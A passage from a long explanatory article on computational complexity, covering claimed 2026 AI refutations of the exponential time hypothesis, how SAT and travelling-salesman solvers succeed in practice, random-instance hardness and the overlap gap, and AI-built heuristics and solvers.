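Williams told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026), but Impagliazzo would have preferred the proof to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

### Subexponential but still infeasible

Dias and Lima also calculated how many variables a formula needs before the general bound, which covers formulas with any number of rules, beats trying every setting. The threshold is about 10³² variables if the hidden constant is 2, and about 10¹²⁶ if it is 3.

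A fairer comparison is with 1.307ⁿ. Even with a hidden constant of 1, which is generous, the general bound would fall below 1.307ⁿ only at around 10⁷⁹ variables, nearly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. For formulas with a limited number of rules per variable, the exponent improves to n/√log n, and with the same constant the bound would fall below 1.307ⁿ at about 810 variables. At that size, both methods take about 10⁹⁵ steps. A machine limited to 10¹⁸ steps could handle about 132 variables under the improved bound and 154 under 1.307ⁿ.

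The actual constants are much worse. According to Majdoddin, for formulas with as many rules as variables, Anthropic's proved bound starts to beat the best older algorithms at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules, or about 2⁴²⁰ after a series of improvements. Majdoddin's paper is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, and some of its other figures are estimates. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT below roughly 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants alone wouldn't make the method usable. The paper cites a calculation by Stefan Szeider that the method in the main text of OpenAI's paper is simply exhaustive search below about 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables, so the enormous sizes aren't just a result of cautious analysis.

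ETH allows algorithms that are fast at practical sizes, such as one that takes 1.001ⁿ steps and could solve formulas of about 41,000 variables in 10¹⁸ steps. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps would refute ETH but could solve formulas of only about 3,600 variables in the same number of steps. Knowing whether ETH is true would therefore teach us little about how large a formula anyone can solve.

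### What falls with ETH and what stands

If either refutation holds, SETH is also false, because for every fixed rule length the new algorithms run faster than exponential time with any fixed base above 1. Brunner and colleagues note that the version for rules of unlimited length remains open. The exponent in Anthropic's bound grows with the square of the rule length, so the bound gives no improvement when the rule length can equal the number of variables in the formula.

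Independent set would get a subexponential algorithm, because it can be translated into 3-SAT with little growth in size, but problems whose solution must form a connected network might not get one. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables for a network of n points. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than n, which is worse than trying every subset of the points.

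If ETH is false, a theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes exponential time" would remain correct but would no longer establish anything about the problem. Its reductions would still be valid, and theorists can combine them with a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out any 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent is n to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^0.99. Under this hypothesis, most of the old limits survive with slightly smaller exponents. Those that depended on a logarithmic factor lose it, so the hypothesis can't always separate two running times that ETH could.

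NP-hardness doesn't depend on ETH. The reductions that connect thousands of NP-hard problems are proved, and 2 to the power n log log n / √log n still grows far faster than any polynomial, so P ≠ NP is as plausible as before and still unproved. In November, the companies claimed to have proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but that doesn't settle P ≠ NP either.

A better solver can overturn an assumed limit, as AI models appear to have done with the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but it can't overturn the time hierarchy theorem or build Stockmeyer and Meyer's circuit with fewer gates than they proved necessary. The proved limits mostly concern unusual problems or require a correct answer to every instance, while limits on tasks such as scheduling and circuit design rest largely on P ≠ NP and similar conjectures. This weakens the case that complexity limits what a superintelligence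 could solve. P ≠ NP has much broader support than ETH had, so ETH's apparent failure is only weak evidence against it.

Refuting an assumption can also help prove new limits. In work published in 2013, Williams showed that even a slight improvement on exhaustive search for certain circuit problems would imply that some other problems have no small circuits of the same type. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the new counting algorithms to prove limits in this way.

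## Why solvers succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case

The best worst-case guarantee for 3-SAT is 1.307ⁿ steps for a formula with n variables, so a machine that can run 10¹⁸ steps is guaranteed to solve formulas of only up to about 150 variables. Engineers who check chip designs routinely work with formulas of hundreds of thousands of variables, and their programs, called SAT solvers, often give an exact answer within an hour. SAT solvers still take exponential time on some formulas. They succeed because many of the formulas people need to solve are far from the worst case, though theorists can only partly explain why.

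### How a SAT solver works

In the early 1990s, most solvers that could give a definite yes or no worked by backtracking. They guessed a switch's setting, followed the consequences, and undid the latest guess when a rule broke. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) describes how *clause learning* took over in the late 1990s. A clause-learning solver also guesses, but it works out why each failure happened and adds a rule that prevents it from happening again.

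A formula with six switches and four rules is enough to show this:

- Rule A: switch 3 is off, or switch 4 is on.
- Rule B: switch 1 is off, or switch 4 is off, or switch 5 is on.
- Rule C: switch 4 is off, or switch 5 is off.
- Rule D: switch 2 is off, or switch 6 is on.

The solver might proceed as follows:

1. It guesses that switch 1 is on. This doesn't force any other switch.
2. It guesses that switch 2 is on. Rule D now forces switch 6 on. Following forced moves like this is called *propagation*.
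3. It guesses that switch 3 is on. Rule A forces switch 4 on, and rule B then forces switch 5 on. This breaks rule C, which is a *conflict*.
4. It traces the conflict backwards. Rule C broke because switches 4 and 5 were both on, and switch 5 was on only because 1 and 4 were. Switches 1 and 4 can therefore never both be on, so the solver adds the rule "switch 1 is off, or switch 4 is off".
5. The new rule doesn't involve switch 2, so the solver jumps back past that guess to the point where only switch 1 was set. The new rule forces switch 4 off, and rule A then forces switch 3 off.

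If the solver guesses again that switch 2 is on, switch 6 follows and every rule is satisfied, whatever the setting of switch 5.

Plain backtracking would have undone only the guess about switch 3. In a larger formula, twenty unrelated guesses might come between switches 1 and 3, and a backtracking solver could run into the same conflict once for each of their about a million combinations. The learned rule prevents all of these repeated conflicts.

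If a conflict occurs when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution. The learned rules then amount to a proof, because each one follows from earlier rules. The organisers of the annual SAT Competition accept a "no solution" answer only if a separate program confirms the proof (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). Such a proof can be exponentially long in the size of the formula.

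Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, which makes the methods easier to compare. On a 2019 computer, Knuth's backtracking solver finished 4 of 200 test formulas in the time allowed, and his clause-learning solver finished 98. When a program simplified the formulas first, the two solvers finished 45 and 104.

### Proving that a route is the shortest

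William Cook, a mathematician who has spent decades solving travelling salesman problems exactly, objects in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* to the popular belief that the problem's hardness makes realistic examples impossible to solve. The Washington Post, for example, reported in 2018 that a computer would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That would be roughly true of a laptop that checked every order, but the best exact solvers use *branch-and-cut* instead.

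Branch-and-cut starts by allowing answers that aren't real routes. It gives each road a number between 0 and 1 for how much of that road the courier uses, so half a road is allowed. The numbers for the roads at each stop must add up to 2, for one way in and one way out. *Linear programming*, a standard technique for minimising a total under limits of this kind, then finds the answer with the shortest total length. Every real route also obeys these limits, so none can be shorter than that answer.

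Suppose three stops lie in the north of a city and three in the south. Roads within each group are 1 km long, and roads between the groups are 10 km long. The shortest answer that meets the limits is two separate triangles totaling 6 km, which isn't a single route. The program therefore adds a *cut*, a further limit that every real route meets but this answer doesn't. Here the cut requires at least two roads between north and south. The shortest answer is now four short roads and two long ones, or 24 km. A real route of that length exists, so it must be the shortest, and the program has proved this without comparing the 60 possible routes.

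On larger problems, the answer may still include half-used roads when the program can find no more useful cuts. The program then *branches*, solving one version in which the courier must use a particular road and another in which the courier can't. It can abandon a branch once its lower limit reaches the length of the best route already found, so a good heuristic for finding routes also speeds up the proof. The number of possible cuts grows exponentially, but the program only looks for those that the current answer breaks. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that linear programming software can prove that an answer of 10¹⁰ numbers is the best under more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ constraints.

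George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced the cutting idea in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 49 American cities. They needed only 26 cuts, according to *Traveling Salesman Problem*. By 1992 the record was a 3,038-point circuit board problem, which a team led by Cook solved on more than 30 idle office computers (Zimmer 1993, in Discover). In 2006 researchers solved an 85,900-point problem from chip manufacturing, using the equivalent of 136 years of computation on a single workstation.

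A more recent record is a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes about 178 days. Between December 2024 and March 2025, Cook, Helsgaun and two colleagues proved that no other order of stops would shorten the estimated time by even one second. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes this problem as the largest based on a road map that anyone has solved exactly.

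The time needed varies enormously. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that computing a tour of 383 Korean mountains took 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer. A tour of 24,727 British pubs took ten months on a fast computer. The 85,900-point problem has about 220 times as many stops as the mountain tour and took about five billion times as long. This comparison is rough because the two computations used different machines, but growth at a rate of 2ⁿ would have multiplied the time by a number with more than 25,000 digits.

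For still larger problems, researchers have settled for proving that a solution is close to the best possible. The World Tour has 1,904,711 towns and other places, and nobody has proved which route through them is the shortest. But Helsgaun's best tour is known to be at most 0.05% longer than the shortest, because it is within 0.05% of a proven lower limit on the length of any tour.

### What makes practical problems easier

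One explanation for the success of SAT solvers is that a few variables often determine all the others. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called such a set a *backdoor*. Once a solver has set these variables correctly, propagation and other fast steps settle the rest. In a delivery-planning formula with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Twelve true-or-false variables have 4,096 possible settings, so a solver given the backdoor could find a solution almost at once. But finding a small backdoor is itself hard in general, so the existence of one doesn't explain how solvers make good guesses without being given it.

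Another explanation is that many formulas consist of parts with few connections between them. Suppose a thousand switches stand in a row, and each rule mentions only three neighbouring switches. A program can work from left to right and remember only which settings of the latest two switches are still possible. It checks about 8,000 combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Treewidth* measures roughly how many switches a method like this has to track at once, including when the connections branch like a tree. The running time grows as 2ᵏ, where k is the treewidth, but only in proportion to the length of the formula, so the method is guaranteed to be fast when k is small. But in many industrial formulas that solvers handle well, k is far too large for this guarantee to help.

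Industrial formulas also tend to have *community structure*: their variables form clusters, with many rules within each cluster and few between them. Researchers have found that this structure correlates with shorter solving times. But in 2016 Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed that random formulas with strong communities can still require exponentially long proofs from clause-learning solvers. The clusters may therefore be a sign of some other property that makes industrial formulas easier.

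Theorists have had more success explaining linear programming. The usual method, *simplex*, treats the possible answers as a many-sided solid and moves from corner to corner as long as the quantity being optimized improves. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built problems with n variables on which a standard version of simplex visits all 2ⁿ corners. Other methods are guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but the earliest, the ellipsoid method, never performed well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász*.

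Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng resolved much of this puzzle in 2001 with *smoothed analysis*. They took any problem, even the worst, and added a small random error to each of its numbers. The expected running time of a version of simplex was then polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the error. The problems that make simplex slow depend on precise numbers, so they are unlikely to stay hard after a small random change. Data from real measurements already contain errors.

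The original polynomial bound on simplex's running time had enormous exponents. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts proved a bound that grows only as 1/√σ, where σ is the size of the random errors. Making the errors 100 times smaller raises this bound tenfold, whereas it would have raised the previous best bound a thousandfold. They also proved that no version of simplex can have a running time that grows much more slowly as σ shrinks. Random errors are still an imperfect model, because real problems contain many exact zeros that noise would remove. In a second 2025 paper, Bach, Huiberts and two colleagues instead modelled features of actual simplex software, such as its tolerance for small constraint violations, and again proved polynomial running time under their assumptions.

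These results explain why each linear program inside branch-and-cut is fast to solve, but not why so few cuts and branches are enough, which is what makes an NP-hard problem manageable. For travelling salesman problems, the lower limit from simple cuts like the one in the six-stop example usually comes within about 1% of the shortest tour, though the proved guarantee is far weaker. For SAT, Fichte and colleagues say there is no good theoretical understanding of what works in practice. Nobody can reliably tell from a new formula's description whether a solver will finish quickly or take impractically long.

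### Better methods and faster machines

Fichte and colleagues measured how much progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms. They took solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019, and ran them on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
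| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 formulas on the old computer and 80 on the new one. The new solvers solved 94 on the old computer and 191 on the new one. Algorithms and hardware contributed similar amounts, and the gain from changing both was about twice the sum of the separate gains. The experiment used only one processor core at a time, which understates what modern hardware can do. It also left out the largest modern formulas because the old computer couldn't handle them, which may understate the progress in algorithms.

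Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for *integer programming*, which is linear programming that requires some of the numbers to be whole. Solvers usually handle it by branch-and-cut. Between about 2001 and 2020, hardware became roughly 20 times faster for this work and algorithms roughly 50 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. For ordinary linear programming, algorithms became about nine times faster. Some earlier estimates were higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a benchmark in which linear programming software improved faster than Moore's law for 21 years, but notes that the head of a company selling such software designed the benchmark.

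If solvers needed 2ⁿ steps for n variables, a thousandfold speed-up would let them handle only ten more variables. But Koch and colleagues found that new software solves in seconds many problems that the old software couldn't finish in any reasonable time. The average speed-up leaves out much of this gain because problems the old software never finished have no old running time for comparison.

More hardware alone sometimes adds very little. In the 2026 SAT Competition, the solver Mallob finished 300 formulas on 32 processor cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. On 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds, it finished 301, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, the research group that develops Mallob. The larger run had five times as much total processor time, but a fifth as much elapsed time.

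### Solvers and heuristics from AI

Language models can now improve solvers. In an early attempt, *AutoSAT*, they searched for better heuristics, and the resulting solver beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4. In August 2025 a modified version of Kissat won the main track of the SAT Competition by solving 327 of 400 formulas, six more than the runner-up. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the solver's developers used three language models to analyse, propose and program the changes. The winning version mainly changed one function, which runs each time the solver restarts its search and chooses between two heuristics for picking the next variable to guess.

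In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues let language models edit entire solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. The models started from five solvers from 2024. In each of 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes, another wrote the code, and a cluster of 800 machines tested the result on the 2024 competition formulas. Automatic checks removed versions that crashed or gave wrong answers. The best version solved 347 of the 2025 competition formulas, compared with 334 for the official winner on the same computers.

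The researchers ran this test themselves, and it was not an official entry. Ding and colleagues' account shows that the winner was also partly the work of language models, although the researchers describe the solvers they beat as designed by humans. The researchers' models started from existing solvers and consistently did worse without an initial set of rules written by people. A gain of 13 formulas in 400 is useful, but much smaller than the gain from clause learning in Knuth's solvers.

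AI has improved faster at writing heuristics for new optimisation problems. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, programmers get a planning or scheduling problem and a few hours or days to write a program that finds the best answers it can. At the ten-hour world finals in July 2025, an OpenAI model came second to Przemysław Dębiak, who finished about 9.5% ahead (Tom's Hardware, *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon*, 2025).

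That December, an AI agent from Sakana AI won a regular four-hour contest against 804 people. The task was to plan the building of machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. The agent made nearly 4,800 calls to two language models, which cost about $1,300. Its program first built a plan step by step and then tried random changes, accepting some that made the plan worse to avoid getting stuck. It also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which helped it beat the approach the problem's author had expected. Across all its contests, however, the agent's rating would have placed it only 66th among active contestants.

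At the world finals in July 2026, OpenAI's system won the heuristic division by a wide margin, even though the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The system also solved all five problems in the division for exact algorithms, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved.

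Aaronson argued that machines can surpass people without solving every hard problem. They only need better heuristics than people have, even if those heuristics are imperfect. Machines now have better heuristics in this kind of contest, but each contest has a precise problem statement and an automatic way to score any answer, and many practical decisions have neither.

### Small problems that defeat standard methods

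The size of a formula is a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, simple counting shows that 13 pigeons can't fit into 12 holes without sharing. Written as a formula, this problem has only 156 true-or-false variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, but plain clause-learning solvers already struggle with pigeonhole formulas of around this size.

The reason lies in how these solvers derive new rules. In the earlier example, the solver combined rules B and C to remove switch 5, which left a rule about switches 1 and 4. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that any proof built only from steps like this must be exponentially long for pigeonhole formulas. This limit is unconditional, and choosing guesses more skillfully cannot avoid it. But it applies only to this method of proof, and the problem is easy with other methods. Each of the 13 pigeons needs at least one place, so they need at least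 13 in total, but the 12 holes provide at most 12. A program that can add up inequalities of this kind finishes almost immediately.

Solvers can also get around the limit by *symmetry breaking*. In the pigeonhole problem, the pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver that has ruled out one arrangement doesn't need to check the same arrangement with two pigeons swapped. The winner of the SAT Competition's main track in 2026 combined the solver Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma.

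Branch-and-cut also struggles with some small problems. By the end of the 1990s, researchers routinely solved practical integer programs with thousands of variables, but *Operational Research* (2023) notes that "market split" problems proved especially hard. In these problems, a company must assign each shop to one of two divisions so that each division gets half the sales of every product. Instances with about 50 shops were already too hard for the branch-and-cut software of the time. Linear programming gives almost no guidance because it can split every shop in half, which meets all the requirements. Even after the program has assigned some shops, fractions of the others can usually make up the difference. Researchers later solved some of these instances with a different method, based on the geometry of grids of points.

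For some small problems, nobody has found a better method or a better way to describe them. These include certain random formulas with several hundred variables and formulas whose solution gives the key to a modern cipher. A formula for a 128-bit key has a backdoor of only 128 variables, because once the key variables are set, propagation can determine the rest. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and for a well-designed cipher no known solver does much better than trying them all.

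## Random problems whose typical instances are hard

SAT solvers do far better on practical formulas than worst-case guarantees suggest. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (Lincoln and Yedidia, 2020) describes two possible reasons. Most formulas might be easy, with a small "hard core" that makes the problem look difficult, or most might be hard, with the formulas people care about forming an "easy core". Researchers can investigate this by generating formulas at random. Typical random formulas do seem to be hard when they have enough constraints per variable, so solvers probably owe much of their success to the structure of practical formulas.

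### Hard on average

*Average-case complexity* concerns instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as formulas with randomly chosen rules. A problem is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of those instances. Leonid Levin founded the theory in the 1980s.

NP-hardness doesn't imply hardness on average, because the reductions that prove it produce instances with a special form that a random draw almost never has. Levin found a problem that is as hard on average as any NP problem with a reasonable distribution, but it is rather artificial, and nobody has shown the same for random 3-SAT.

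Some random instances are hard even though no adversary chose them. People sometimes dismiss hardness results because real problems don't come from an adversary, but the lack of an adversary doesn't guarantee that a problem is easy. In *Researcher develops new tool for understanding hard computational problems that appear intractable* (2022), David Gamarnik, a professor of operations research at MIT, makes the point that nature isn't an adversary.

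### Random formulas near the threshold

Each rule in a random 3-SAT formula uses three variables picked at random, with a coin flip for each to decide whether turning it on or off satisfies the rule. *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems* (Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2015) puts the critical density at 4.267 rules per variable. Large formulas with fewer rules per variable almost always have a solution, and those with more almost never do. The figure comes from a calculation in statistical physics that agrees with experiments. Mathematicians have proved the corresponding prediction only for formulas with sufficiently long rules.

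Counting explains part of this. A given setting of the switches satisfies a random rule with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m rules has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. For 100 variables, that is about 8 million solutions with 400 rules but only 0.00002 with 600. The average drops below one at about 5.19 rules per variable. The actual threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above one between 4.267 and 5.19.

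*The random K-satisfiability problem* notes that, in experiments, the hardest random formulas lie close to the threshold. With few rules, there are so many solutions that simple methods find one. With many rules, a solver runs into conflicts after a few guesses. Near the threshold of 4.267, it may have to set a large share of the variables before a conflict shows that an early guess was wrong.

Far above the threshold, a program that always answered "no solution" would almost always be right, but it would prove nothing. Uriel Feige conjectured that no efficient program can recognise even half of the unsolvable random formulas above the threshold if it never answers "no solution" to a formula that has one (described in Vyas and Williams, 2020, *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*).

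### Solutions that nobody can find

Solutions to random 3-SAT formulas are easier to find than the theory might suggest. Marino and colleagues tested backtracking survey propagation on formulas with up to a million variables, far more than any worst-case guarantee covers. Near the threshold of 4.267 clauses per variable, the solutions fall into many separate clusters. The method estimates how each choice would affect the number of clusters, sets variables to keep as many clusters as possible, and sometimes reverses earlier choices. Its running time grew almost in proportion to the formula's size, and the results suggest that it works nearly up to the threshold.

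When each rule has four variables, solutions exist up to about 9.931 rules per variable. Marino and colleagues extrapolated that their method would reach about 9.9, though at the sizes they tested it found no solutions above 9.883. The best method proven to succeed at the time reached only 5.54.

The gap widens for longer rules. According to Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, random formulas with k variables per rule have solutions up to about 2ᵏ ln 2 rules per variable, while the best known algorithm with a guarantee works only up to about 2ᵏ ln(k)/k. The ratio between these two limits grows without bound as k increases. For ten variables per rule, *On the Solution-Space Geometry of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* reported in 2006 that solutions exist up to at least 704 rules per variable, while the best proven algorithm worked only up to about 173.

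Exponential-time algorithms can solve formulas in this gap, and they run faster on random formulas than on the worst ones. Vyas and Williams showed that the PPZ algorithm saves a fraction of the exponent proportional to log(k)/k on random formulas, compared with 1/k in the worst case. Lincoln and Yedidia raised the saving on random formulas to (log k)²/k with an algorithm that still takes exponential time. It tests many random settings and searches only near those that satisfy unusually many rules.

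If the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are correct, they would also take subexponential time on random formulas, but they are not known to be faster at practical sizes.

### Cliques in a random network

Gamarnik gives the example of a club in which every pair of members has a 50% chance of being friends. A *clique* is a group whose members are all friends with one another. In a very large club of n members, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members.

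In a club of a million members, the largest clique almost certainly has 33 members. The formula gives 40, but it is accurate only for much larger clubs. There are about 10¹⁶¹ ways to choose 33 members, and each group is a clique with probability 1 in 2⁵²⁸, so there are about 130 cliques of 33 on average. The average number of cliques of 34 is only about 1/2,200.

A greedy search picks any member, discards everyone who isn't that member's friend, and repeats with those left. Each round removes about half of them, so the search ends after about log₂ n rounds, with a clique of around 20. Richard Karp published a simple method with this performance in 1976 and challenged others to beat it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that finds cliques larger by a fixed percentage as n grows.

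Repeating the greedy search with different random choices can find larger cliques, but each additional member takes far more attempts than the last. By a rough calculation, finding a clique of 28 would take about 10¹⁶ attempts, and finding one of 33 would take more than 10³⁶.

P ≠ NP doesn't explain this difficulty. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the largest clique in every network. But Gamarnik notes that nobody has used P ≠ NP to prove any hardness result for the random version.

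In a related problem, someone generates a random club, secretly picks k members and makes them all friends. This *planted clique* becomes much easier to find once k is around √n, which is 1,000 for a club of a million. Each member normally has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500. Planting a clique of 10,000 gives each of its members about 5,000 extra friends, so they stand out. Planting a clique of 100 adds only about 50, too few to stand out from the normal variation.

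Better methods combine weak evidence from many members. *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) cites one that finds planted cliques of about √(n/e) members, or 607 when n is one million, in nearly linear time. No known polynomial-time method finds the planted clique when its size k grows more slowly than √n, even though it may be far larger than any clique that arose by chance.

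### Why so many methods stop at the same point

The *overlap gap property* explains why whole families of algorithms fail. Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan first used it to show the limits of algorithms that search for large independent sets, which are groups of points with no two linked. In a random network of n points with d links each on average, the largest independent set contains about 2n ln(d)/d points when n and d are large, but simple methods find sets only about half that size.

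Gamarnik and Sudan showed that any two independent sets above about 85% of the maximum size differ in either a small or a large fraction of the network's points, never an intermediate one.

Because of this gap, *stable* algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the network changes slightly, cannot always find near-best independent sets. Suppose one could, and it is run on a random network and again after each change as the links are redrawn one pair at a time until the whole network is new. The first and last networks are unrelated, and near-best sets for them are provably far apart. Since each redraw changes the answer only slightly, some answer along the way must lie at an intermediate distance from the first. But the overlap gap also applies to near-best sets from different networks in the sequence, so no near-best set can lie at that distance, and the algorithm must fail on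 at least one of the networks.

Later proofs, which compare many answers at once instead of two, lower the barrier from 85% of the maximum to about 50%, the most that known methods reach. The barrier applies to local algorithms, which decide on each point using only what lies within a fixed number of links. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (2020) extends such limits to low-degree polynomials, which combine only a few parts of the input in each term, and to certain circuits and noisy forms of gradient descent.

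The best known algorithm for random k-SAT finds solutions at densities (clauses per variable) up to about 2ᵏ ln(k)/k. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) shows that when k is large and the density is more than about 4.9 times that level, the chance that a low-degree polynomial finds a solution approaches zero as the formula grows, even though many of these formulas have solutions.

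These theorems don't depend on P ≠ NP, but they apply only to particular kinds of algorithm. Gamarnik thinks the same limits may well hold for every polynomial-time algorithm. Proving that for cliques in random networks would prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the largest clique in any network.

### When the overlap gap misleads

Some easy problems also have an overlap gap, so a gap doesn't show that a problem is hard for all algorithms. Suppose each rule in a random formula covers three switches and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be on. The solutions can form widely separated clusters, but treating the rules as equations and eliminating variables, as in high-school algebra, finds a solution quickly. Elimination isn't stable, because changing one equation can change much of the answer. Researchers used to treat algebraic examples like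 this as exceptions, according to *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026). Then the shortest-path problem in certain random networks turned out to have an overlap gap too, although standard methods solve it easily.

Separate clusters don't always make a problem hard either. In the *symmetric binary perceptron*, the task is to choose a plus or minus sign for each of n numbers so that many random weighted sums all stay close to zero. Nearly all solutions are isolated from one another, but algorithms solve the problem when there are few enough sums, because they don't need to find a typical solution. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) describes the conjecture that these algorithms find rare regions where solutions are densely packed. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026)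 proves the result in its title without using an overlap gap.

### Neural networks against simple methods

In 2022 Martin Schuetz and colleagues reported that a graph neural network matched or beat existing solvers on problems with up to millions of variables. Such a network stores numbers at each point of a graph and repeatedly updates them using the numbers at neighbouring points. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi compared the independent sets found by Schuetz's network with those found by a greedy method that always takes the point with the fewest remaining links. On random graphs with five links per point, the greedy method found sets 6% larger. For a million points, it ran more than 10,000 times faster on a laptop.

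In their reply to the comment, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected that sparse graphs favour greedy methods and that neural networks might do better on dense ones. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had already said that the sparse graphs were probably easy and proposed testing graphs with more than 16 links per point.

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested denser graphs and newer AI methods. On random graphs with 3,000 points and 100 links per point, the conventional solver KaMIS, using one processor thread, found independent sets of 201.5 points on average. The best learning-based method found 194.1, the greedy method 183.6 and another learning-based method 171.4. KaMIS's lead generally grew as graphs became larger or denser, contrary to what Schuetz and colleagues had hoped.

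*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) estimates the density at which each method stops solving large random formulas.

| Method | 3-SAT, rules per variable | 4-SAT, rules per variable |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT (neural) | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT (neural) | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 |
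| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Limit for solutions to exist | 4.267 | 9.931 |

Focused Metropolis search performed best overall. It is a simple random search that repeatedly changes variables in unsatisfied clauses. QuerySAT almost matched it on 3-SAT but fell well behind on 4-SAT. The neural networks had trained on formulas of at most 256 variables, which put them at a disadvantage on larger ones.

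A graph neural network that makes only a fixed number of updates is a local algorithm, because each point receives information from only a fixed distance away. The overlap gap therefore limits the network no matter how well it learns. Skenderi and colleagues let the number of updates grow with the size of the formula, which avoids this particular barrier.

These tests reveal little about a general AI system, which wouldn't have to solve the problem inside a neural network. It could run KaMIS, or try to improve it, as language models have already done with SAT solvers.

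### Can greater intelligence always find a better heuristic?

When the overlap gap rules out a class of algorithms, a superintelligence can't get around the limit by designing a better algorithm in that class. Even the best possible stable algorithm for finding large independent sets would do no better than about half the maximum size on large enough random networks. To do better, a superintelligence would have to find a different kind of algorithm, and nobody knows whether one exists for this problem or for random cliques. Elimination solves the odd-or-even formulas by exploiting their algebra, but random 3-SAT has no known structure of that kind.

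Decades of failed attempts are some evidence that no such algorithm exists. Similar evidence supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which now appears to be false. The evidence that these random problems are hard is somewhat stronger, because very different methods stop working at about the same point and proofs explain why many of them do.

But these barriers describe very large instances and can be misleading at practical sizes. For the graphs with 3,000 points and 100 links per point, the formula for half the maximum gives 138 points, but even the greedy method found more than 180. Wu and colleagues also found that KaMIS performed well on sparse random graphs with a million points, where a conjectured barrier should have made large independent sets hard to find.

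In the club of a million, a laptop can find a clique of about 20 members. A superintelligence with more hardware but no new kind of algorithm could find one several members larger, but probably not one of 33. Few people need the largest clique in a random network, so this limit would matter little. Hard random instances matter more in cryptography, where people deliberately choose them to keep secrets.

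## Near-best answers and where they too become hard

The courier's problem is NP-hard to solve exactly, but a firm that can accept a route 1% longer than the shortest may still find one quickly. For some NP-hard problems, fast algorithms can get as close to the best answer as anyone likes, while for others it is NP-hard to guarantee even a very rough answer.

Theorists compare these problems by their *approximation ratio*, the guaranteed factor between the value of an algorithm's solution and the best possible value. An algorithm with a ratio of 3/2 for the shortest route never returns a route more than 50% longer than the shortest one, and one with a ratio of 0.9 for the largest profit always earns at least 90% of the maximum. The guarantee covers every instance, so the algorithm may do much better on most of them.

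### As close as you like

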